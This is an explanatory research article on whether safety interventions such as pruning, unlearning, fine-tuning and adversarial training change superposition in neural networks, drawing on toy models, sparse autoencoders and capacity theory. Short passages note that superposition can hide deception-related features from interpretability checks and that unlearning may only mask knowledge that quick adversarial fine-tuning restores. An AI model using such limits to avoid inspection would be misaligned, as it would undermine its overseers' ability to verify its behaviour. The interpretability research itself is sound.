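# Do Safety Interventions and Retraining Increase Superposition in Neural Networks?

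## Superposition, polysemanticity and the question of capacity

A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. The properties then have to share numbers, so a person cannot read one property off each activation. This is a central difficulty for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations.

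Developers also train networks for safety, teaching them to withstand attacks, refuse dangerous requests or lose dangerous knowledge. If such training increased superposition, it would make a network safer in one respect but harder to inspect. Experiments can test whether it does, but the answer depends on exactly what researchers measure.

### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for example that a sentence is in French or that a picture shows a floppy ear. Most research on superposition treats each feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each of a layer's activations. Each feature present in the input adds a vector in its direction, with a length that depends on how strongly the feature is present, and the layer's state is the sum of these vectors. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent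 words inside a language model, gave an early hint that features are directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts as directions. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Adding a concept's direction to a model's activations often shifts its behaviour as expected, but researchers have found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several dimensions.

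There is also no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of the vocabulary used since, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not insist on it. Anyone who wants to count features in a real network has to choose a definition first.

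A neuron, in the strict sense, is one axis of a layer whose architecture makes the axes special. Usually an activation function makes them special by acting on each number separately. The ReLU, for instance, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Other layers have no special axes. For example, every layer in a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If we rotated the axes of that stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the network would be the same as before.

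Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for images of cats and for images of cars. Polysemanticity is common in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of their neuron's variance.

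### Why polysemanticity is not superposition

Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity. If a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features, some neurons must respond to more than one. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two features and two neurons. If each feature starts with its own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. This is polysemanticity without superposition, because the directions are still at right angles and reversing the rotation recovers both features exactly.

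Training can produce the same result. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and regularization or noise during training can then keep them there. Bereska and Gavves suggest that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may also contribute by encouraging redundancy, with each feature spread over several neurons.

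Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons in a word embedding or a residual stream, because these have no neurons in the strict sense. But if a layer does have neurons and represents more features than it has neurons, at least some of those neurons are polysemantic.

Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. Chan guessed that a substantial fraction does, but conceded that he had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, and Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. So if neurons respond to more concepts after an intervention, that alone does not show that the network has packed its features more tightly.

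Superposition causes interference between features. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions overlap. When one feature is present, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up part of it, and this false signal is called interference. It can be small in a large space, since the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues call a representation superposition only if a decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy, which excludes cases where directions overlap so much that information is lost.

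### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks for which they chose the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with value zero, with probability S, which is the feature sparsity. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network maps the n numbers into a smaller number m of hidden dimensions and then rebuilds them:

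h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. The transposed matrix Wᵀ reads each feature back along the same direction. The bias b is a constant added to each output before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

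A trained network can give a feature its own dimension, represent it in dimensions shared with other features, or not represent it at all.

Without the ReLU, making features share dimensions never lowers the network's loss. Elhage and colleagues split the loss of this linear network into a benefit from representing more features and a penalty for interference. Beyond m features, the penalty always outweighs the benefit, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

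The ReLU changes this because it sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose that only one feature is present and that another feature's direction points away from it. The readout for the absent feature is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero, which is correct. Negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is present, and when features are sparse, inputs rarely contain more than one.

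The smallest case has two features and one dimension. A network can store one feature as +1 and the other as −1, which is called an antipodal pair. Shi and colleagues calculate the errors for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. The readout fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the hidden value is zero. The expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores one feature and always reports the other as absent has an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing has the lower error for any p between zero and one half.

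In the same example, a purely linear readout of the antipodal pair recovers only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. Many interpretability researchers test for a feature with a linear probe, which is a readout of this kind, so a poor probe score does not necessarily mean that the feature is gone.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues gave the model two hidden dimensions and trained it on five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two antipodal pairs. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

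In a pentagon of arrows of length one, each arrow is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. The interference between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. The table shows the readout for one input, and then for a second input in which two features are present.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
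|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: feature 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout Wᵀh | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU, bias −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input: features 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the ReLU, no bias | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the large negative interference on features 3 and 4 without changing feature 1, but the small positive interference on the neighbours remains. A bias of −0.31 removes that too, but it also cuts the true signal from 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows can partly make up for the loss. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the model outputs exactly 1 for feature 1 at full strength and 0 for its neighbours, but at half strength it outputs 0.28 for feature 1 instead of 0.5. The trained pentagons were a compromise,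 with a slight negative bias and arrows that ended slightly off the unit circle.

The arrangement fails on the second input. Features 1 and 3 are present, but the strongest readout is for feature 2, which is absent and lies between them. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 2% of inputs, so the error hardly matters. That figure rises to 81% if each feature is present half the time, and storing five features this way would not work.

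The toy-model measure of superposition is features per dimension, calculated as the squared Frobenius norm of W (the sum of its squared entries) divided by the number of dimensions, m. Five arrows of length one in two dimensions give 5/2, or 2.5. A second measure is the fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. It is the squared length of the feature's arrow divided by the sum of the squared overlaps along its direction, including its overlap with itself. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or two fifths, so the five fractions add up to the two available dimensions.

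Features per dimension needs to be interpreted with some care because it depends on the features' lengths as well as their number. The lengthened pentagon above scores 3.6 but still has five features.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained language model W is unknown, and researchers have to estimate the feature directions from activations. Their usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. Given an activation vector h, it computes z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), a list much longer than h, and from this a reconstruction ĥ = W_out z. Training minimises

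L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of those entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_out is its direction. Designers normally fix the length of these columns at one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate. A common variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

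An SAE latent is an estimate and may not match any feature of the model, so the number of latents does not establish how many features the model has. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs whose latents duplicate one another, and others in which a specific latent absorbs part of a general one. They also point out that SAEs can find interpretable features in a network without superposition.

### How an intervention could crowd a network

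Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, so that it stops making those errors. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and developers use it to make language models refuse harmful requests. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove or suppress chosen knowledge, such as abilities related to biological threats (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Pruning sets weights or whole neurons to zero. Developers mostly prune to make models cheaper to run, seldom for safety, but no other method reduces a network's capacity so directly. They often retrain the pruned network to recover lost accuracy.

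Safety interventions could increase superposition because a layer has limited capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) shows that representing one feature better comes at the expense of others. An intervention may reduce capacity, as pruning does, or add something new to represent, such as the difference between a request to refuse and a request to answer. If the network also keeps its old features, the overlaps between features have to grow. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps between different features add up to 7.5, which is the minimum for five unit vectors in a plane, while the minimum for six is 12.

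Unlearning could increase or decrease superposition. If it removes knowledge from the network, it frees capacity. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the best current methods. Such quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. In that case, the intervention added a way of hiding the knowledge without freeing any capacity.

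Denser packing would matter most for the strongest claims about a model, such as the claim that it will never deceive its users. Elhage and colleagues argue that showing this would ideally involve listing all of the network's features, which superposition makes difficult. Superposition also makes simpler checks less reliable. For example, comparing a model's activations with those from known examples of deception might reveal a similar direction, but unrelated features also have similar directions under superposition. The harm from denser packing would depend on how far interpretability can get, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records significant disagreement among experts about that.

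An intervention could plausibly increase superposition, but it can also make a network drop features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarial training does this in toy models, and that superposition falls. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al., 2025) finds that whether superposition rises or falls depends on how demanding the task is for the size of the network.

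### Three ways to become harder to inspect

A model that is "harder to inspect" after an intervention may have changed in any of three ways, and studies do not all measure the same one.

The number of features per dimension may have risen, which would be an increase in superposition in the strict sense. This happens when the same layer represents more features, or a narrower layer represents as many as before, and interference between features grows.

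Concepts per neuron may have risen. A researcher who reads the network neuron by neuron then has a harder job, whatever the cause.

Alternatively, the tools may no longer fit the model. A frozen SAE, which is trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the altered one, can fail because features have moved or because new ones have appeared. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) notes that comparisons of language models before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good replies) find refusal features that the tuning introduced. A frozen SAE may have no latent for these features.

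The 45-degree turn raises the number of concepts per neuron from one to two but leaves features per dimension at one, because the two features are still at right angles in two dimensions. An SAE trained before the turn has one latent for each axis, so feature 1 alone now sets both latents to 0.71 and the reading is wrong. Training a new SAE on the turned network would fix the reading, though it would take some computing time. A new SAE would not undo a real rise in features per dimension, because the extra interference would be in the network itself.

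## What theory predicts when room shrinks or demands grow

How an intervention affects packing depends on how a layer divides its dimensions among features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines the capacity of a single feature from the feature directions:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Capacity is the toy model's fraction of a dimension, which was 0.4 for each feature in the pentagon. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, capacity is also the share of the variance in a feature's readout Wᵀh that comes from the feature itself. In the pentagon, the other 60% is interference, some of which the ReLU then removes.

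The capacities of the features in a layer add up to at most m, the layer's number of dimensions. To prove this, we can put the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ in a table with one row for each of the n features. The rows span at most m dimensions because the feature vectors Wᵢ lie in an m-dimensional space. If we scale each row to length one, the capacity of feature i is the square of row i's i-th entry. Since row i is a unit vector in the span, this square is at most the squared length of the projection onto the span of the unit vector along the i-th axis. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the dimension of the span, which is at most m.

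When a layer uses all its room, the average capacity is therefore m/n, the inverse of the number of features per dimension.

### Which features get room

Training should give capacity to the features that reduce the loss most. At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if adding capacity beyond that would still reduce the loss by more than this amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first small addition would reduce the loss by less.

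Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network that has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using only m neurons that square their inputs. Its expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term is the loss from representing features at the wrong strength, and the second is the loss from interference. Here k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴ for features with mean zero and variance one. Sparse features have high kurtosis, so interference matters less for them. If a feature's value, when present, is drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, k is 1.8 divided by the probability that the feature is present.

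If k is 3 or less, which here means that features are present on at least 60% of inputs, the m most important features get a dimension each and the rest get nothing. Above 3, features can share. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance is above a threshold λ and nothing if it is below 2λ/(k − 1). In between, its capacity is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

The threshold λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to m, so it rises when the layer loses a dimension. The table applies the formula to six features, each present on 5% of inputs, so k = 36.

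| Importance of the feature | Capacity in three dimensions | Capacity in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (one feature) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (four features) | 0.49 each | 0.25 each |
| 0.15 (one feature) | 0.02 | 0 |

The most important feature keeps its dimension, the middle four get about half as much room as before, and the weakest disappears. The layer now holds five features in two dimensions instead of six in three, so they are packed more densely, at 2.5 per dimension, up from 2.

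In the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, being important protects a feature less from having to share dimensions. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that model on six features in three dimensions, a feature could end up sharing even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

### Losing one dimension

Suppose a three-dimensional layer stores six equally important features as three antipodal pairs, then loses a dimension. The network can drop a pair, drop one feature and arrange the other five as a pentagon, or keep all six.

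| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Capacity of each feature | Sum of squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs in three dimensions (before) | 2 | 1/2 | 6 |
| Two pairs in two dimensions | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Pentagon in two dimensions | 2.5 | 2/5 | 7.5 |
| Hexagon in two dimensions | 3 | 1/3 | 12 |

Lost room does not by itself imply denser packing, since a network that drops a pair still has two features per dimension.

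The toy models give different predictions about which option training favours. In the quadratic model, equally important features with kurtosis above 3 all stay and get m/n of a dimension each, so packing becomes denser. Elhage and colleagues gave the ReLU model 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and report that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned. Features per dimension then depends on sparsity, not width, so a narrower network would represent fewer features at the same density.

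They also note that their two-dimensional models do not store six independent features as a hexagon. A hexagon did appear when the features came in three pairs, the two features in each pair always occurred together, and each pair was present on at most about 5% of inputs. As the pairs became more frequent, the network merged the two features of each pair into a single direction, one pair after another. Merging is another way a network can respond to lost room, and it leaves fewer, coarser features.

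The disagreement probably has to do with how many features the task offers relative to what the layer can represent. The ReLU model with 400 features always had far more available than it could use. A layer that already represents everything its task requires may be able to pack features more tightly before it has to drop any. As a rough rule, the number of features per dimension should be the smaller of what the task offers per dimension and the maximum that the features' sparsity makes worthwhile. Suppose a task has 60 features and that maximum is 3 per dimension. A layer of 30 dimensions would have 2 features per dimension, and a layer of 20 would have 3. A layer of 10 would also have 3, but it would have dropped half of the features.

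These predictions describe the best arrangement, which an altered network may never reach. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, the usual training method, has trouble moving a network from one geometric arrangement to another. The arrangement left by pruning also depends on how the features line up with the neurons. If each of the three pairs lies along its own neuron, deleting a neuron deletes a pair. But if the deleted neuron is at the same angle to all three pairs, all six features survive as a hexagon, with arrows 18% shorter than before. The squared Frobenius norm per dimension is still 2 then, and it would rise to 3 only if retraining restored the arrows to their old length.

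### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound gives a lower limit on overlap for any arrangement of n unit arrows in m dimensions. At least one pair must have an overlap, positive or negative, of size

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

It follows from a result by Shi and colleagues, who show that the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least n(n − m)/m. Dividing this minimum by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average, and the largest squared overlap must be at least the average.

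For 100 features, the bound rises from about 0.20 in 20 dimensions to about 0.30 in 10, and the minimum total of squared overlaps rises from 400 to 900. The network would have to drop all but 16 of the features to bring the bound back to 0.20 in 10 dimensions.

Dropping half of the features would restore the old density of five features per dimension, but the bound would still be 0.29. Each feature would have the same minimum total interference as before, but from fewer, larger overlaps. So a narrower layer can have stronger interference between individual features even if the number of features per dimension stays the same.

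The bound is much less sensitive to added features. Going from 100 features to 120 in 20 dimensions raises features per dimension from 5 to 6, but the bound rises only from 0.201 to 0.205. It stays below 0.224 no matter how many features the layer represents. An experiment that measured only the largest overlap could easily miss this kind of crowding.

How well features can be read back depends more on how many are active at once than on how many there are in total. Shi and colleagues review a result by Garg and others on how wide a layer must be for one linear readout to recover every combination of k active features. For a fixed accuracy, the required width grows nearly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. By this measure, many rare features take up little room, while features active on most inputs take up a lot.

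### The expected sign for each intervention

Unlearning that deletes a feature frees the room it occupied. Elhage and colleagues tested something similar in a model that arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. As they made one feature rarer, the other four first moved into part of its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs, so features per dimension fell from 2.5 to 2. The fall may not last in a network that had been dropping features for lack of room. More free room lowers λ, and further training could bring in features that were previously too weak to be represented.

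Unlearning that only masks a feature frees no room, and the network may also need a new feature that detects when to suppress the old one. Superposition should therefore stay the same or increase slightly. For example, adding one masking feature to 100 features in 20 dimensions raises features per dimension from 5 to 5.05. A mask that is active on many inputs would need more room. In the extreme case, it takes a whole dimension, leaving 19 for the other 100 features.

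When a new task adds features, they make packing denser if the layer has spare room and displace weaker features if it doesn't. How easily new features fit also depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to represent features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. New features that never occur with the old ones should therefore be easier to add.

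Adversarial training mainly raises the penalty for interference between features, because an attacker can search for the inputs where interference does the most harm. In the quadratic model, raising this penalty has the same effect as lowering kurtosis, and a large enough penalty stops features from sharing dimensions.

| Intervention | What changes | Expected features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
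| Pruning neurons | Fewer dimensions | Higher if the network keeps most of its features, unchanged if it drops them in proportion |
| Unlearning that deletes | Fewer features | Lower, unless other features take the room |
| Unlearning that masks | The same features and perhaps a mask | Unchanged or slightly higher |
| Training on a new task | More features | Higher if there is slack, otherwise about the same |
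| Adversarial training | Costlier interference | Lower, unless robustness requires many new features |

Pruning single weights does not fit neatly into the first row, because it restricts where the arrows can point without necessarily removing a dimension. The total capacity cannot exceed the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions its columns span, and a matrix can lose many entries without losing rank.

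### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

The predictions so far are about features per dimension, but concepts per neuron can rise even when there is plenty of room, and one cause is chance. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al.) shows how this happens in a ReLU autoencoder trained with L1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations. The penalty pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero with equal force, while the benefit of representing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Larger weights therefore grow while smaller ones shrink, until the feature sits on a single neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

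In a network with m neurons, two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training pushes at least one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output hides the interference, so nothing separates them. Half of the collisions have opposite signs, so with n features the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula, which gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. Adding neurons reduces polysemanticity slowly, since collisions stop only when the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features.

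In the narrowest network, features per dimension is 1, as it would be if every feature had its own neuron. But 64 neurons carry two features each and another 64 carry none. The capacities add up to 192 out of a possible 256, because each of the 128 features that share a neuron has a capacity of only one half. A total well below m is a sign that features share neurons by accident rather than for lack of room.

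The training data made such accidents easy because each input contained exactly one feature. A reader of the report predicted that most of the polysemanticity would disappear if features sometimes occurred together, since the shared neuron would then cause errors. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but the effect was worth measuring. If the mechanism also operates in larger networks, resetting neurons to random weights and retraining them could create new collisions between features without adding any features.

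A second cause is noise. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) uses information theory to explain why. It treats a network as a noisy channel and uses "capacity" to mean the amount of information the network can carry, not a feature's share of a dimension. Suppose dropout erases a fraction q of the neurons in each of N layers. A code without redundancy loses that fraction again at every layer, so a capacity of C falls to about C(1 − q)ᴺ. A redundant code can correct the errors as it goes and carry about C(1 − q) through all the layers. With q at 20% and ten layers, the redundant code keeps about 80% of the original capacity, compared with 11% for the code without redundancy.

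Noise should raise the number of concepts per neuron while lowering the amount of information the layer can carry, because redundancy spreads features over several neurons. A researcher who judged crowding by polysemantic neurons would therefore conclude that it had increased when it had decreased.

Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from the inputs used to test for it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to show a neuron responding to several concepts can contain the same word used in different senses. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be detecting one word but be counted as responding to two concepts.

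## Toy models: adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see. One explanation is that these changes exploit interference between features. If so, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Researchers can test this prediction directly in toy models, where they know every feature.

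### How an attacker uses interference

Before the bias and the ReLU, the toy model's readout of feature i is the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j. Without superposition, the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ between different features are zero, so an attacker can change the readout only by changing feature i. With superposition, the attacker can also raise the readout by adding a little of every feature whose overlap with feature i is positive and subtracting a little of every feature whose overlap is negative.

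Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and every overlap has size 0.20, the minimum under the Welch bound. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, with a value between 0 and 1, a typical input vector has a norm of about 1.8. An attacker who targets one feature's readout with a budget of 10% of that norm can change each of the other 99 features by 0.018. Each change shifts the readout by less than 0.004, but together they shift it by 0.37, so an absent feature can appear present at over a third of full strength.

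In this example, the features actually present in the input cause about as much interference as the attack does. But the sign of that interference varies from input to input, and training sets the bias to suit its usual strength. The attack adds more interference, which always pushes in the wrong direction.

The most damaging attack on a single feature's readout changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the one being read. If the feature vectors have length one and the attack has length r, the readout shifts by r/√Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the capacity of the feature being read, so the squared error is r²/Cᵢ. In a full layer with n features and m dimensions, the average capacity is m/n, so this error should grow roughly in proportion to the number of features per dimension. In the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions, the error is 2.5 times as large as it would be if each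 feature had its own dimension.

Elhage and colleagues observed this pattern in 2022. They attacked their models with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input norm, and vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Attacks that followed the gradient of the loss had worked badly on very sparse data, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and then had no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one.

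"Toy Models of Superposition" briefly tested adversarial training, using the best attack on a randomly chosen feature. Superposition fell, but it disappeared completely only when the attacks reached 80% of the input norm. The paper did not pursue adversarial training further because it was complicated and required a lot of compute.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, confirmed the mechanism in a small classifier. The network compresses an input containing evidence for several classes into a few dimensions, then has to name the class with the most evidence. To change its answer from class j to class k, the best attack changes each component of the input in proportion to the overlap between that component's direction and wₖ − wⱼ, where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two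 classes. A standard iterative gradient attack, which does not use this formula, found nearly the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the calculated optimum was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions.

With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% at one class per dimension to 11.1% at four. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. They leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work.

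### Training against the attack

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using a toy model with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They first trained 30 models on clean data at different feature densities (the probability that a feature is present), from 1 to 0.1. Sparser features led to more superposition, as expected.

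Gorton and Lewis then attacked the models with perturbations of 10% of the average input norm. They mainly used an attack that adds a little noise to the input and then takes one step along the gradient of the loss. They also used the attack from Elhage and colleagues, which targets one output and so may have little effect on the total error. Vulnerability rose with features per dimension under both attacks, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the Elhage attack.

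Changing the density also changes the inputs on which the models are compared. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are open for an attack to pass through.

To test the reverse direction, Gorton and Lewis trained new models at the same densities for 150,000 steps, on a loss that weighted clean and attacked inputs equally. The adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained at the same density. They also compared the overlaps in one model of each kind and found that mean interference was about twice as high in the ordinary one.

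They describe this as the first demonstration, to their knowledge, that robustness affects superposition, although the short experiment by Elhage and colleagues had already suggested it. They trained their models on adversarial inputs from the start. Adversarial training might change an already trained network less, since gradient descent has trouble moving between geometric arrangements.

Features per dimension did not fully predict vulnerability. Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped at the densities where models stored their features as antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but one possible reason is that a feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, and the ReLU lets through at most one of the two outputs at a time. Robust models were also often harder to attack than expected from their features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern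 of overlaps affects vulnerability as well as the total amount.

They explain the main result by saying that ordinary training minimises average interference, while adversarial training minimises the worst interference an attacker can produce. They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it, but the antipodal pair shows how it could work. If each feature is on 5% of the time, sharing a dimension gives an expected error of 0.005 on clean inputs, against 0.05 for storing only one feature. An attack of length r adds about 2r² to the error when the features share, because the attacker can push on both, and r² when only one is stored. Storing one feature therefore gives a lower error than sharing once r exceeds 0.21, and storing neither gives the lowest error above 0.22.

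Sparsity gives much less protection against adversarial attacks, because an attacker can cause errors on almost any input, not only on the rare ones that contain both features.

An earlier paper, *Feature Purification* (2020), proposes that ordinary training leaves small "dense mixtures" of many features in the weights, and that adversarial training removes them through local changes. The features could then survive, with cleaner directions. The toy model can do little of this cleaning, because the squared overlaps between 100 unit arrows in 20 dimensions add up to at least 400. The network can get below that only by dropping features or shortening arrows.

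Evidence from image networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis found indirect signs of less superposition in robust versions of ResNet-18, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training increases the estimated number of features in some networks.

### Fewer features or shorter arrows

The features-per-dimension measure depends on the arrows' lengths as well as their number, so it can fall without any features disappearing. For example, 100 arrows of length one in 20 dimensions give 5 features per dimension. Removing half of the arrows reduces the measure to 2.5, and so does shortening all 100 by 29%.

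Shortening all the arrows equally doesn't change the angles between them, so every feature keeps the same capacity and the features are as crowded as before. But each overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is half as large, so shorter arrows alone could produce the twofold difference in mean interference that Gorton and Lewis found. They also report that robust models had "strikingly similar" geometries to ordinary models trained at the same sparsity, as we would expect if the arrows had mostly become shorter.

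There is a good reason to expect shorter arrows. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, analyse a model that predicts y as xᵀβ, where β is a list of weights. The worst perturbation of length δ increases the error on each example from |y − xᵀβ| to

|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖

The added term is proportional to the size of the weights, so adversarial training shrinks them, much as an explicit penalty on large weights would. Once δ passes a threshold, the best weights are all zero.

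Researchers can separate lost features from shortened arrows by using a count that ignores overall length. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the participation ratio

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

where r now stands for the effective number of represented features. It is 50 if half of the arrows are gone, but stays at 100 if all of them are 29% shorter.

For models trained on clean data, the squared norm is usually a fair count of the features a model kept. When Guo and colleagues trained narrow toy models on equally frequent features, the feature vectors split into a group with lengths near zero and a group with lengths near one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same split across different model sizes and degrees of superposition. These results don't show whether adversarially trained models follow the same pattern, and Gorton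 and Lewis do not report how many features their robust models kept.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Adam Elimadi, counts the features that models drop. It uses the same model size, loss and number of training steps as Gorton and Lewis, and treats a feature as dropped if its arrow is shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsities tested (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90).

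At least part of the fall in features per dimension therefore came from dropped features, but Elimadi does not say how much came from this and how much from shorter arrows among the features that remained. Elimadi chose this range of sparsities because robust models consistently drop more features in it, so the consistency across the four sparsities is weaker evidence than it looks. At a sparsity of 0.7 or below, both kinds of model dropped most of their features, and at 0.98 or above both kept all of them.

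### Robust and non-robust features

Elimadi explains the losses with a distinction that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) drew in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For a classifier whose label y is either +1 or −1, they define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it predicts the label. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each input. A useful, non-robust feature helps on clean inputs, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its link with the label.

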